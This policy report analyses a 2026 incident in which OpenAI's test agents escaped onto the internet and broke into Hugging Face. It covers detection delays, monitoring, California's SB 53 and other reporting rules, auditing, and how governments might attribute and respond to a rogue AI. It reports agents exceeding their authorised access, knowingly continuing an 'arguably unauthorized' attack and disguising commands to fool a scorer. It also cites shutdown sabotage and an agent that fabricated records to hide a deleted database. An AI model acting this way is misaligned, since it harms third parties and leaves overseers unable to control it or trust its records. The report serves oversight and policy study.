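The table separates the attack on Hugging Face from the three incidents inside OpenAI. OpenAI publicly described those three at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Attribution to OpenAI's agents | Notice to victim or government | Public disclosure |
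|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | 26 May | About 26 May, by an OpenAI team | On detection | OpenAI's own systems | By 5 August |
| Agents control the package server | 26 June | Partly on 27 June, fully on 5 July | 27 June | OpenAI told the software's maker on 6 July | By 5 August |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face told police by 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | Breach on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
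| Agents control an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's own systems | By 5 August |

The dates are more certain than the times of day. Dubach reports that, in Hugging Face's reconstruction, agents first ran a command with full control of an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's log records what seems to be the same step at 11:34.

### Which stage was slowest

Hugging Face was slowest at identifying the intruder. It noticed the intruder and shut it out in about two days, but a week later it still didn't know who it was, and it found out only because OpenAI called.

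Hugging Face could contain the attack on its own servers without knowing who was behind it, but only OpenAI could stop the agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers. While nobody knew this, OpenAI's tests continued for another six days and the agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems. Not knowing the source could also have had political consequences. For several days in July, nobody at Hugging Face could have ruled out that the model came from a Chinese company. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks readers to imagine that it had: "This would be an international crisis."

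OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in of 11 July. Its worst delay came earlier, between seeing the behaviour and deciding that it justified a halt. A team saw agents on the internet more than six weeks before the break-in, and on-call staff understood much of what was happening two weeks before it. On 27 June the sensor worked, but the people who read the alert let the test continue, so better sensors would not have helped. OpenAI acted within hours once it treated the matter as an emergency, on 5 July and again on 19 July.

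Hugging Face's containment may also have done less to stop the attack than the dates suggest, because the attack was already fading when the company cut it off. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but they don't know why. Daily totals from Hugging Face's report, as given in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, fell from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

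### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system checks a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around security. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs this way, but not the tests in which the attack took place.

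The claim is plausible. The agents had been back on the internet for about three days before they got anything out of Hugging Face's servers, so there was plenty to notice. They also reasoned openly. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. A day's warning would have been enough, since OpenAI took five and a half hours on 19 July to stop the test after an alarm.

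But OpenAI ran this check on an incident it had already studied. It says it used hindsight when reviewing the incident to make its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor improved in that way should do well on the same incident, so the check doesn't show how well it would do on an unfamiliar one. No published review from outside the company has confirmed the figure, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

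An earlier alarm would have helped only if staff had also reacted differently than they did on 27 June. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff must pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they had followed that rule in June, the test would probably have stopped two weeks before the break-in, without any new monitoring.

Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions by making one command look like another. Wijk and colleagues found that this had made about 7% of the transcripts they assessed partly false. OpenAI replies that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its monitors read. The agents were trying to fool the program that would score their test, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to fool people. The monitors would face a much harder test from a system that set out to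 deceive them.

### Why a takeover attempt could look different

These agents were trying to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions to copy. The attack gained them nothing. Most already had the hidden data they needed. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it as well, but OpenAI's version did not. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to the account that Schneier quotes, the only customer content it opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests.

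OpenAI could end the incident by stopping its own test, so it falls into Class 0 in Gruetzemacher's scheme even though the harm reached other companies. An agent trying to escape might have spent those 13 hours inside Hugging Face setting up copies of itself elsewhere. The incidents also come from a single developer, whose staff could switch off the system without asking a court, a regulator or a cloud company.

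Every detection in the series also depended on the agents being conspicuous. They scanned a network, crashed a server and made unusual requests with stolen credentials. An agent that worked slowly and left no messages might not have triggered any of these alarms. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the attack, it found that agents in other tests had got into a few more outside accounts.

Any table of delays leaves out the incidents nobody has found, which makes detection look faster than it is. If people noticed half of all incidents after five days and never noticed the rest, the recorded average would still be five days. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives the personal view of one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

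OpenAI itself supplied most of the times for events inside the company. Wijk and colleagues didn't see the company's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their task. They had over a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". METR has since called for investigators to have more access after incidents like this one. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Interviews would be most relevant to the longest delay, since investigators cannot learn from the agents' transcripts why the people on call on 27 June let the test continue.

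## Finding out that a company is doing something risky

OpenAI's staff knew in late May 2026 that agents had reached the internet without permission, but the public didn't learn of it until August. The agents were working on OpenAI's own computers, where no regulator, customer or journalist could watch them.

For weeks or months before an advanced AI model is released, usually only the developer's staff and a few chosen testers can use it. Staff may test it with some safeguards switched off, and may already rely on it for research. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an unreleased model speeds up a company's research tenfold. The safety team asks for a pause, but managers refuse because a less careful competitor might catch up. Within days or months, nobody understands the experiments well enough to direct them. Employees see most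 of the warning signs, but officials see hardly any unless someone tells them.

That someone could be the company, an employee or an outside evaluator. Officials can also look for physical traces, such as electricity use.

### Incident reports

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The text of California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

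- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception

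A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near those figures. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the narrower scope was a mistake. News coverage, such as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, tends to describe the threshold as death, injury or catastrophe. That description omits deception, the only item on the law's list that can apply before anyone is hurt.

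A regulator might have tried to use the deception clause in July, because some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands during a test that measured hacking rather than deception. But the law covers only deception aimed at the developer, and OpenAI says the target was the scoring program. The company would also have held most of the evidence about what the agents were trying to deceive.

A fifteen-day reporting deadline is too long for a government that wants to help stop an incident. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, so a report would have been due on 3 August, five days after the company shut down the last version of the model it knew of. A report that late can still help other companies avoid the same mistake.

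The deadline also starts when a company discovers an incident, but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. At OpenAI, one team's discovery took weeks to reach the leaders responsible for incident response. A company that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and can lawfully report fewer. OpenAI itself wants California to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

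SB 53 has one provision aimed directly at unreleased models. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and cover only what the company chose to assess.

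The arrangement relies on companies to be honest. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the basic idea of letting companies design their own safety practices and giving public bodies the means to check their claims. ARI, an American advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way of checking, so the state has to rely on journalists, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

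Outsiders sometimes notice when a company fails to publish a risk assessment. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control. But the group could notice this only because OpenAI had released the models.

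### Faster deadlines and wider definitions

In November 2026, a panel appointed by Newsom recommended stricter reporting rules. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, CalMatters reports. According to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, they would also have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. The legislature has not yet acted on the recommendations. Wiblin, who supports them, notes that a law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028 unless legislators used a faster procedure.

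Removing the injury requirement would close the largest gap, but companies could still argue about what counts as loss of control. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to that term after the Hugging Face attack. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her view that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on a task that OpenAI had given the models. A company could use the same argument to justify not reporting an incident. A duty to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers would be harder to dispute, because it doesn't depend on why the model acted.

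A 48-hour deadline would also produce more reports that turn out to be wrong or trivial, and the state would need enough qualified people to sort through them. SB 53 already lets companies amend a report later, so the first one could be short.

Other governments have chosen deadlines between these two. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights elsewhere), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The EU requirement applies to models on the European market, so it may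 not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

A state can also demand documents, but it needs a reason first. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, ten weeks after the company admitted its role in the attack (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He sued on 16 November, calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has. Bonta also said that the company had not given details of dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). If he is right, the state still lacked a full account almost four months after OpenAI's admission, despite the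 subpoena and the public scandal.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can warn a government on the day something happens, and can describe risks that reporting forms don't cover. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. In court, the employee has to show only that the warning contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the warning.

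The protection is strong, but it covers only the few employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments to the bill narrowed the coverage to this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who trains models and stumbles on a hidden message board might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still apply to her, but it mostly covers reports of law-breaking, and much risky AI research is legal.

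Contractors and former employees are not covered employees either. A company could therefore hire contractors for its most sensitive safety tests, leaving the people who know most with little protection. Former employees no longer fear dismissal, but a confidentiality agreement may still bind them. Wasil and colleagues quote a 2024 statement by former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said such agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. The November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees.

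Whistleblowing also requires somebody to be alarmed. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June were very unlikely to report it to the attorney general.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. CalMatters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI say they will commit to such monitoring. Wasil and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement two years earlier, modelled on the inspectors that the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants. A resident inspector attends meetings and talks to staff, so she may learn of a problem before managers decide whether to report it.

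A nuclear inspector, however, works for the government, and the plant's owner cannot make her leave. Anthropic and OpenAI have made promises, which they could withdraw or interpret narrowly. Much also depends on what evaluators can see. Someone who only tested the finished model in June would have learned nothing about the agents on OpenAI's package server. She would have needed to see the security alerts or talk to the people who read them.

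Evaluators who rely on a company's goodwill also have a reason not to annoy it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" because they want the labs to keep working with them, CalMatters reports. METR does this kind of work itself, so the pressure applies to it too. Saurous did not say that an auditor had hidden a finding, but the pressure could have a milder effect, such as leading an auditor to leave a worrying but uncertain observation out of a report.

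This pressure remains despite the voluntary accord that OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies promised "robust internal controls", and the Associated Press reported that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee. If an auditor reports to a company's board, the government learns of the findings only if somebody passes them on.

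State laws go further, though only Illinois has made auditing compulsory. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. California passed two laws this year that support auditing but don't require companies to hire auditors. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

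The November recommendations would make auditing compulsory in California too. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence. It would also consider choosing which auditor examines which company, which would be a more direct remedy than any code of ethics for the problem Saurous described. Auditors would give regulators their findings unredacted, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The main practical obstacle is that, according to Wiblin, there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth.

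### Chips, electricity and satellite images

Large AI projects are hard to hide physically. Chip makers know who buys their products, cloud companies know who rents their servers, and data centres need grid connections and cooling equipment. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images and building permits.

A rough calculation shows what such evidence can reveal. Suppose a site has 100,000 advanced chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10^14 calculations a second during training. The time it needs to reach SB 53's threshold is

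10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site draws 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. An official who saw that electricity use could conclude that the owner was able to train a frontier model in a month.

The official could not tell whether the owner was doing so, because the same chips might be answering customers' questions. Electricity readings also would not show whether a model was behaving well or attacking another company. For example, monitoring OpenAI's power supply in July would not have revealed the agents' message board.

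Commercial records have similar limits. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. Such checks could expose a foreign group that rents thousands of chips under a false name, and perhaps a rogue system doing the same. They would reveal little about a developer that owns its data centres. A company could also try to stay below a threshold by dividing its purchases among subsidiaries or spreading a project over several sites.

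California's panel would ask companies to report each quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. This figure would be more informative about conduct, because the share would rise as a company handed its research over to its models. But companies would report the figure themselves, and Wiblin warns that they will relabel AI research unless legislators define it carefully.

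### What Washington could detect in 2024, and what has changed

Wasil and colleagues examined whether the US government could have noticed an AI emergency in 2024. They wrote three scenarios: a runaway research project, a foreign state stealing a model's weights, and a published model that helps people make biological weapons. For each one, they asked how officials would find out, whether the news would reach someone senior, and what that person could do. Because this was a paper exercise, it could identify missing duties and offices but not measure how fast real officials would act.

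At the time, the government got its information mainly through an executive order by President Biden. The order required developers of powerful models to report their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests, and owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. It did not require anyone to run safety tests. If engineers noticed a dangerous ability during training but outside a formal test, the company did not have to report it.

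The paper also describes how officials might mishandle a warning. A junior official might not know whom to tell. A senior official might not understand why a model that speeds up AI research is a security matter, and might dismiss the report. The proposed remedies include a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise such emergencies, a dedicated preparedness office, regular drills, and perhaps monthly interviews with researchers at the three to five leading developers.

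President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the federal reporting duties described in the paper no longer exist. Congress has not replaced them, although members have introduced bills. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now do part of the job. The closest thing to the proposed hotline is a confidential portal where companies and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. It is linked from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page of the state's Office of Emergency Services. Embedded evaluators have gone from a proposal to a voluntary pledge. Regular interviews would cost little and need no new technology, but none of the state laws requires them.

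### An incident on a Monday

Suppose a large Californian developer is training a model it has told nobody about. On Monday morning, the model's agents use stolen passwords to break into another company's servers. Nobody is hurt. By the afternoon, an engineer at the developer understands what has happened. The table shows when a government could find out through each channel, assuming the laws in force in December 2026 and the delays from July.

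| Channel | First government body to hear | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | State attorney general | Monday evening at the earliest | An employee is alarmed enough to call |
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on the company's terms | Monday or Tuesday | The evaluator can see this training run |
| SB 53, 24-hour rule | Police or a similar authority | Tuesday | Someone's life or health is in imminent danger |
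| Proposed 48-hour rule | Office of Emergency Services | Wednesday | California enacts it |
| Victim's report | Police | By Saturday | The victim notices, as Hugging Face did |
| Victim and developer compare evidence | Whichever body they tell | Wednesday of the second week | One of them contacts the other |
| SB 53, 15-day rule | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday of the third week | The model deceived its developer in the way the law describes |
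| Summary of internal risks | Office of Emergency Services | Up to three months later | The company assessed the event |
| Chip sales, electricity, satellites | None | Never | |

On these facts, no California rule requires the company to report the break-in as an incident if the model didn't deceive its developer. The government would probably hear first from the victim, who wouldn't know where the attack came from. In July, it took nine days to identify the source.

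The 48-hour rule would help more than any other change in the table, because it doesn't require an injury or a brave employee. But it still depends on the engineer, because if she concludes on Monday afternoon that the break-in is a harmless quirk of the test, the company may not count it as an incident. An evaluator with access to the same alerts could check the company's judgement.

A report can also go unread. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review what companies send but sets no deadline. The office may pass a report to the federal government but isn't required to. Under the November recommendations, California could order an emergency shutdown, but only if an official had read the report while the model was still running and recognised what it described.

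## Recognising a rogue system and deciding when to act

When something interferes with a power company's computers, how officials should respond depends on the cause, which could be a criminal gang, a foreign state, a rogue AI or a faulty software update. Police can arrest the gang, diplomats can threaten the state, and engineers can withdraw the update. To stop a rogue AI, responders have to cut it off from the computers it runs on, wherever those are.

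Criminals and states use AI agents, so proof that an agent carried out an attack doesn't show whether a person told it to. The amount of damage doesn't show whether a system has gone rogue either, because a bad update can do as much harm as a deliberate attack.

### Warning signs and what they prove

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts watched for signs that an enemy was preparing to attack, such as troop deployments. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, apply the same method to AI. They drew on four closed-door discussions with AI companies, researchers and policy experts. They list seven "indicators", behaviours that could mean an AI system is slipping out of control. Two are manipulation (exploiting vulnerable users, or working with other AI systems to escape controls)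 and drift (a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release). The table covers the other five.

The list is meant for tracking how far such behaviour has spread. The paper doesn't compare these signs with the traces a human attacker leaves, so the last column is an inference beyond the paper.

| Indicator | Possible evidence | What it would support | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Odd permission requests, unexpected network connections, data leaving the system | Something is gaining access it shouldn't have | That an AI system chose to do it; every burglar does the same |
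| Self-preservation | A disabled shutdown script, weights copied to another server | Someone or something wants the system to keep running | That no person is involved; thieves copy weights too |
| Deception | False statements to operators, different answers in tests and in real use | Operators can't trust the system's account of itself | Intent; models also make honest mistakes |
| Scheming | Missing or invented reasoning, good behaviour only under observation | The system may have a hidden aim | Where the aim came from; an insider could have trained it in |
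| Goal misgeneralisation | Skilful pursuit of the wrong aim in a new setting | The fault may lie in training, with no outside attacker | That the system will resist correction |

How strongly a sign of rogue behaviour points to an AI depends on where it is found. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made this rarer, but some models still did it. Palisade's researchers controlled the computer, so they could rule out an outside hacker. An investigator who finds a disabled shutdown script at a power company can't rule out a hacker, because hackers also disable whatever might interrupt them.

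Finding out who is giving the orders and who benefits helps investigators tell a rogue system from one used by criminals or a state. Criminals usually want money, and a state's targets tend to fit its interests. Records that show an agent choosing its own next steps, with no instructions from a person, would point towards a rogue system. The developer usually holds those records. In July 2026, nobody connected the attack on Hugging Face with OpenAI's agents until the two companies compared evidence. A government that suspected an AI agent could start by phoning the leading developers and asking each to search its systems for passwords stolen in the attack. The calls would cost almost nothing, but they would fail if the agent had copied itself to rented servers or ran on published weights, since no company would then have the records.

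An intruder can also fake much of this evidence. A rogue system could demand a ransom in a gang's name, and a state could claim that an AI system had escaped from one of its laboratories.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels, from 0 (no signs) to 5 (control has failed, corrections don't work, and the harm is widespread). At Level 1, signs appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 a consistent pattern of them. The description of Level 4 mentions widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, but it is unclear whether a Level 4 emergency has to meet all four conditions.

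That ambiguity matters for one of the paper's examples. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing, then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the loss. The paper classes this as deception, self-preservation and scheming, so the case meets every condition for Level 4 except widespread incidents, though the paper also describes it as isolated and quickly contained. An official who didn't require every condition to be met would declare a severe emergency over one database, while one who did would have to wait until incidents were widespread. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the systems may be in use at scale by then.

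### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran, beginning in spring 2025, in which participants faced an attacker they couldn't identify. A different group each time, 50 people in all, played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven who had held senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

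In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they are trying to achieve.

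Every group debated who was most likely behind the attack and whether China was involved. Participants regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war that would call for a forceful response and moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. They wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China, if terrorists were responsible. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess about the attacker could rule out the right response.

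Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

An example shows why such steps are attractive. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that China is responsible, 30% that terrorists are, 20% that a rogue AI is and 10% that the cause is a software fault. Isolating a compromised data centre helps in the first three cases, so it has a 90% chance of being useful. Mobilising against China has a 40% chance of being the right response and could be disastrous otherwise. A joint lockdown with China has a 20% chance of being useful if it works only against a rogue AI. Better attribution would matter a great deal for the last two choices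 but very little for the first.

Participants also disagreed about the public's role, which two groups discussed without settling. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, as a kind of civil defence. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. In all four groups, participants doubted that the government could shut down selected machines and infrastructure, and they didn't know which to disconnect first.

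The exercise made attribution easier than it would be in reality, because the facilitators supplied the answer after a week. In July 2026, two cooperative companies needed nine days for attribution. The exercise also couldn't test whether China would have agreed to help, because all the participants played American officials.

### Recommendations on detection, escalation and containment

Participants wanted a response plan written before the crisis. Somani and colleagues had recommended such preparations in July 2025, in the RAND study that found no clear thresholds for an emergency response.

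For detection, they want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it. Developers and researchers should standardise their tests, and governments should share more information, including about who has large amounts of computing power. Developers should also write procedures for passing warnings upwards and rehearse them regularly. Governments should consider making incident reports compulsory, and should set up protected channels for whistleblowers.

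For containment, they ask developers to prepare fast, flexible measures and governments to help protect model weights from theft. They also call for research on containment, because firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. Even good containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Some of this has since happened, at least partly. For example, California now requires certain incident reports, and OpenAI has tightened its rule on severe alerts. There are still no shared criteria, so escalation procedures have no agreed trigger. Rehearsals would have helped OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June only if the procedure had listed the agents' behaviour as grounds for stopping the test.

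### A rule for acting on weak evidence

One way to set a trigger is to compare the cost of acting with the loss that acting would prevent on average. Officials should then act if

p × L × q > K.

Here p is the probability that the threat is real, and L is the loss if it is real and nobody acts. Acting reduces the probability of that loss by q and costs K. Dividing both sides by L × q gives the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile:

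p > K/(L × q).

Suppose that closing several cloud regions would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss. Closing them is worthwhile if the chance of that loss with the regions open is above 10/(1,000 × 0.5), or 2%. If the risk is above that threshold, officials should close the regions even if they think the alarm is almost certainly false.

The next table applies the rule to a cheap, reversible step and to a national shutdown as well. All the figures are invented.

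| Step | Cost, K | Cut in probability, q | Threshold if L is $1 trillion | Threshold if L is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one data centre for a day | $10 million | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Close several cloud regions | $10 billion | 0.5 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Shut down networks nationally | $300 billion | 0.6 | 50% | 5% |

Isolating the data centre is worthwhile even if the chance that the system is rogue is only 1 in 10,000, while the national shutdown requires a chance of at least 50%. Officials therefore have reason to isolate the data centre first and investigate while it is isolated. They should then judge the next step only by what it adds. If isolating the data centre has already provided 0.1 of the 0.5 cut in probability, closing the regions adds 0.4 and the threshold for closing them rises to 2.5%.

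Waiting for better evidence also has a downside, because q falls as a system spreads. Suppose that on Monday p is 3% and q is 0.5. Closing the cloud regions would prevent an average loss of $15 billion, so it is worth its $10 billion cost. By Tuesday, investigators have found more evidence and p is 9%, but the system has copied itself widely and q is only 0.1. Although p has tripled, the same measure would now prevent an average loss of $9 billion, which is less than it costs.

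### False alarms and unlimited losses

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. That figure is the probability that a catastrophe will ever happen. Officials shouldn't use it as p, the probability that a particular alarm is real, which may be far lower.

Suppose that 100 of a million strange events on computer networks involve a rogue system. A detector that catches 99% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. The chance that an alarm is real is then about 1%, which is too low to justify closing the cloud regions. If a second detector, equally accurate and fully independent, checks every alarm, about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, and the chance rises to about 50%. But two detectors that read the same log are not independent,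 because a system that has altered the log can fool both.

Acting at a threshold of 2% means accepting many false alarms. If officials close the regions 50 times, each time with p at exactly 2%, they will be wrong 49 times on average. The closures cost $500 billion in total and prevent $500 billion in losses on average, so by this calculation the policy just breaks even.

In practice, the later closures would work less well than the first. After several false alarms, some cloud companies would delay or go to court, and voters would ask why the government kept closing their bank's servers. If this resistance cut q from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold would double to 4%. A patient adversary could deliberately cause false alarms to provoke this resistance. Officials should therefore count lost trust as part of K, which makes repeated use of disruptive measures harder to justify. Less disruptive measures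 suffer much less from this problem because people tolerate false alarms that cause them little trouble, as they do with smoke alarms.

The rule also breaks down when L has no limit. If officials value human extinction at $10 quadrillion, the threshold for the national shutdown falls to 1 in 20,000. If they treat the loss as infinite, the faintest suspicion justifies any measure. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". Nobody can reliably distinguish a probability of 1 in 20,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, so the decision would depend on a number that officials had largely guessed.

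Drastic measures also carry extreme risks. A national shutdown could cut hospitals off from their suppliers, and a rival state might mistake it for preparation for war. Because both acting and not acting could lead to catastrophe, the rule gives no clear answer.

A government could cap L and, for the most drastic measures, also require a minimum p and confirmation from independent sources. This would prevent a shutdown based on one odd log entry, but a minimum of 20% would also bar officials from taking those measures against a 10% chance of catastrophe. The rule is much more useful for deciding how readily to take steps that cause little disruption than for deciding whether to shut down a country.

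### What governments need to agree beforehand

A rogue system may have copies in several countries, and one country's threshold for acting doesn't bind the others. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that governments negotiate "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis and keep them ready to sign. Negotiators would settle the main duties and wording, but divide the text into modules so that governments could choose the parts that suited the crisis. Chatham House's example is a draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American-led negotiators had a text on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before enough governments supported it, and agreement came relatively quickly once they did, in 2016.

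The precedent is more useful for making rules in the years after a crisis than for responding to the crisis itself. A prepared text might cut negotiations from years to months, but responders might have only days to deal with an escaped agent. Chatham House's proposal for "red lines" is more relevant to an emergency. Governments would agree in advance that crossing a certain line, such as using AI to design a biological weapon, triggers a set procedure. Chatham House also recommends private channels between leaders and joint investigations by allied countries. It cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning, because a lack of evidence about the virus's origin led to rival accounts that deepened political divisions.

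Participants in all four of RAND's exercises wanted a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. In September 2026 the two governments announced one, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government announced a channel for "AI incidents". Neither quoted sentence defines an incident. The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and planned its next exchange for November.

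The public results in November were modest. Shortly before Trump travelled to China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two countries were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

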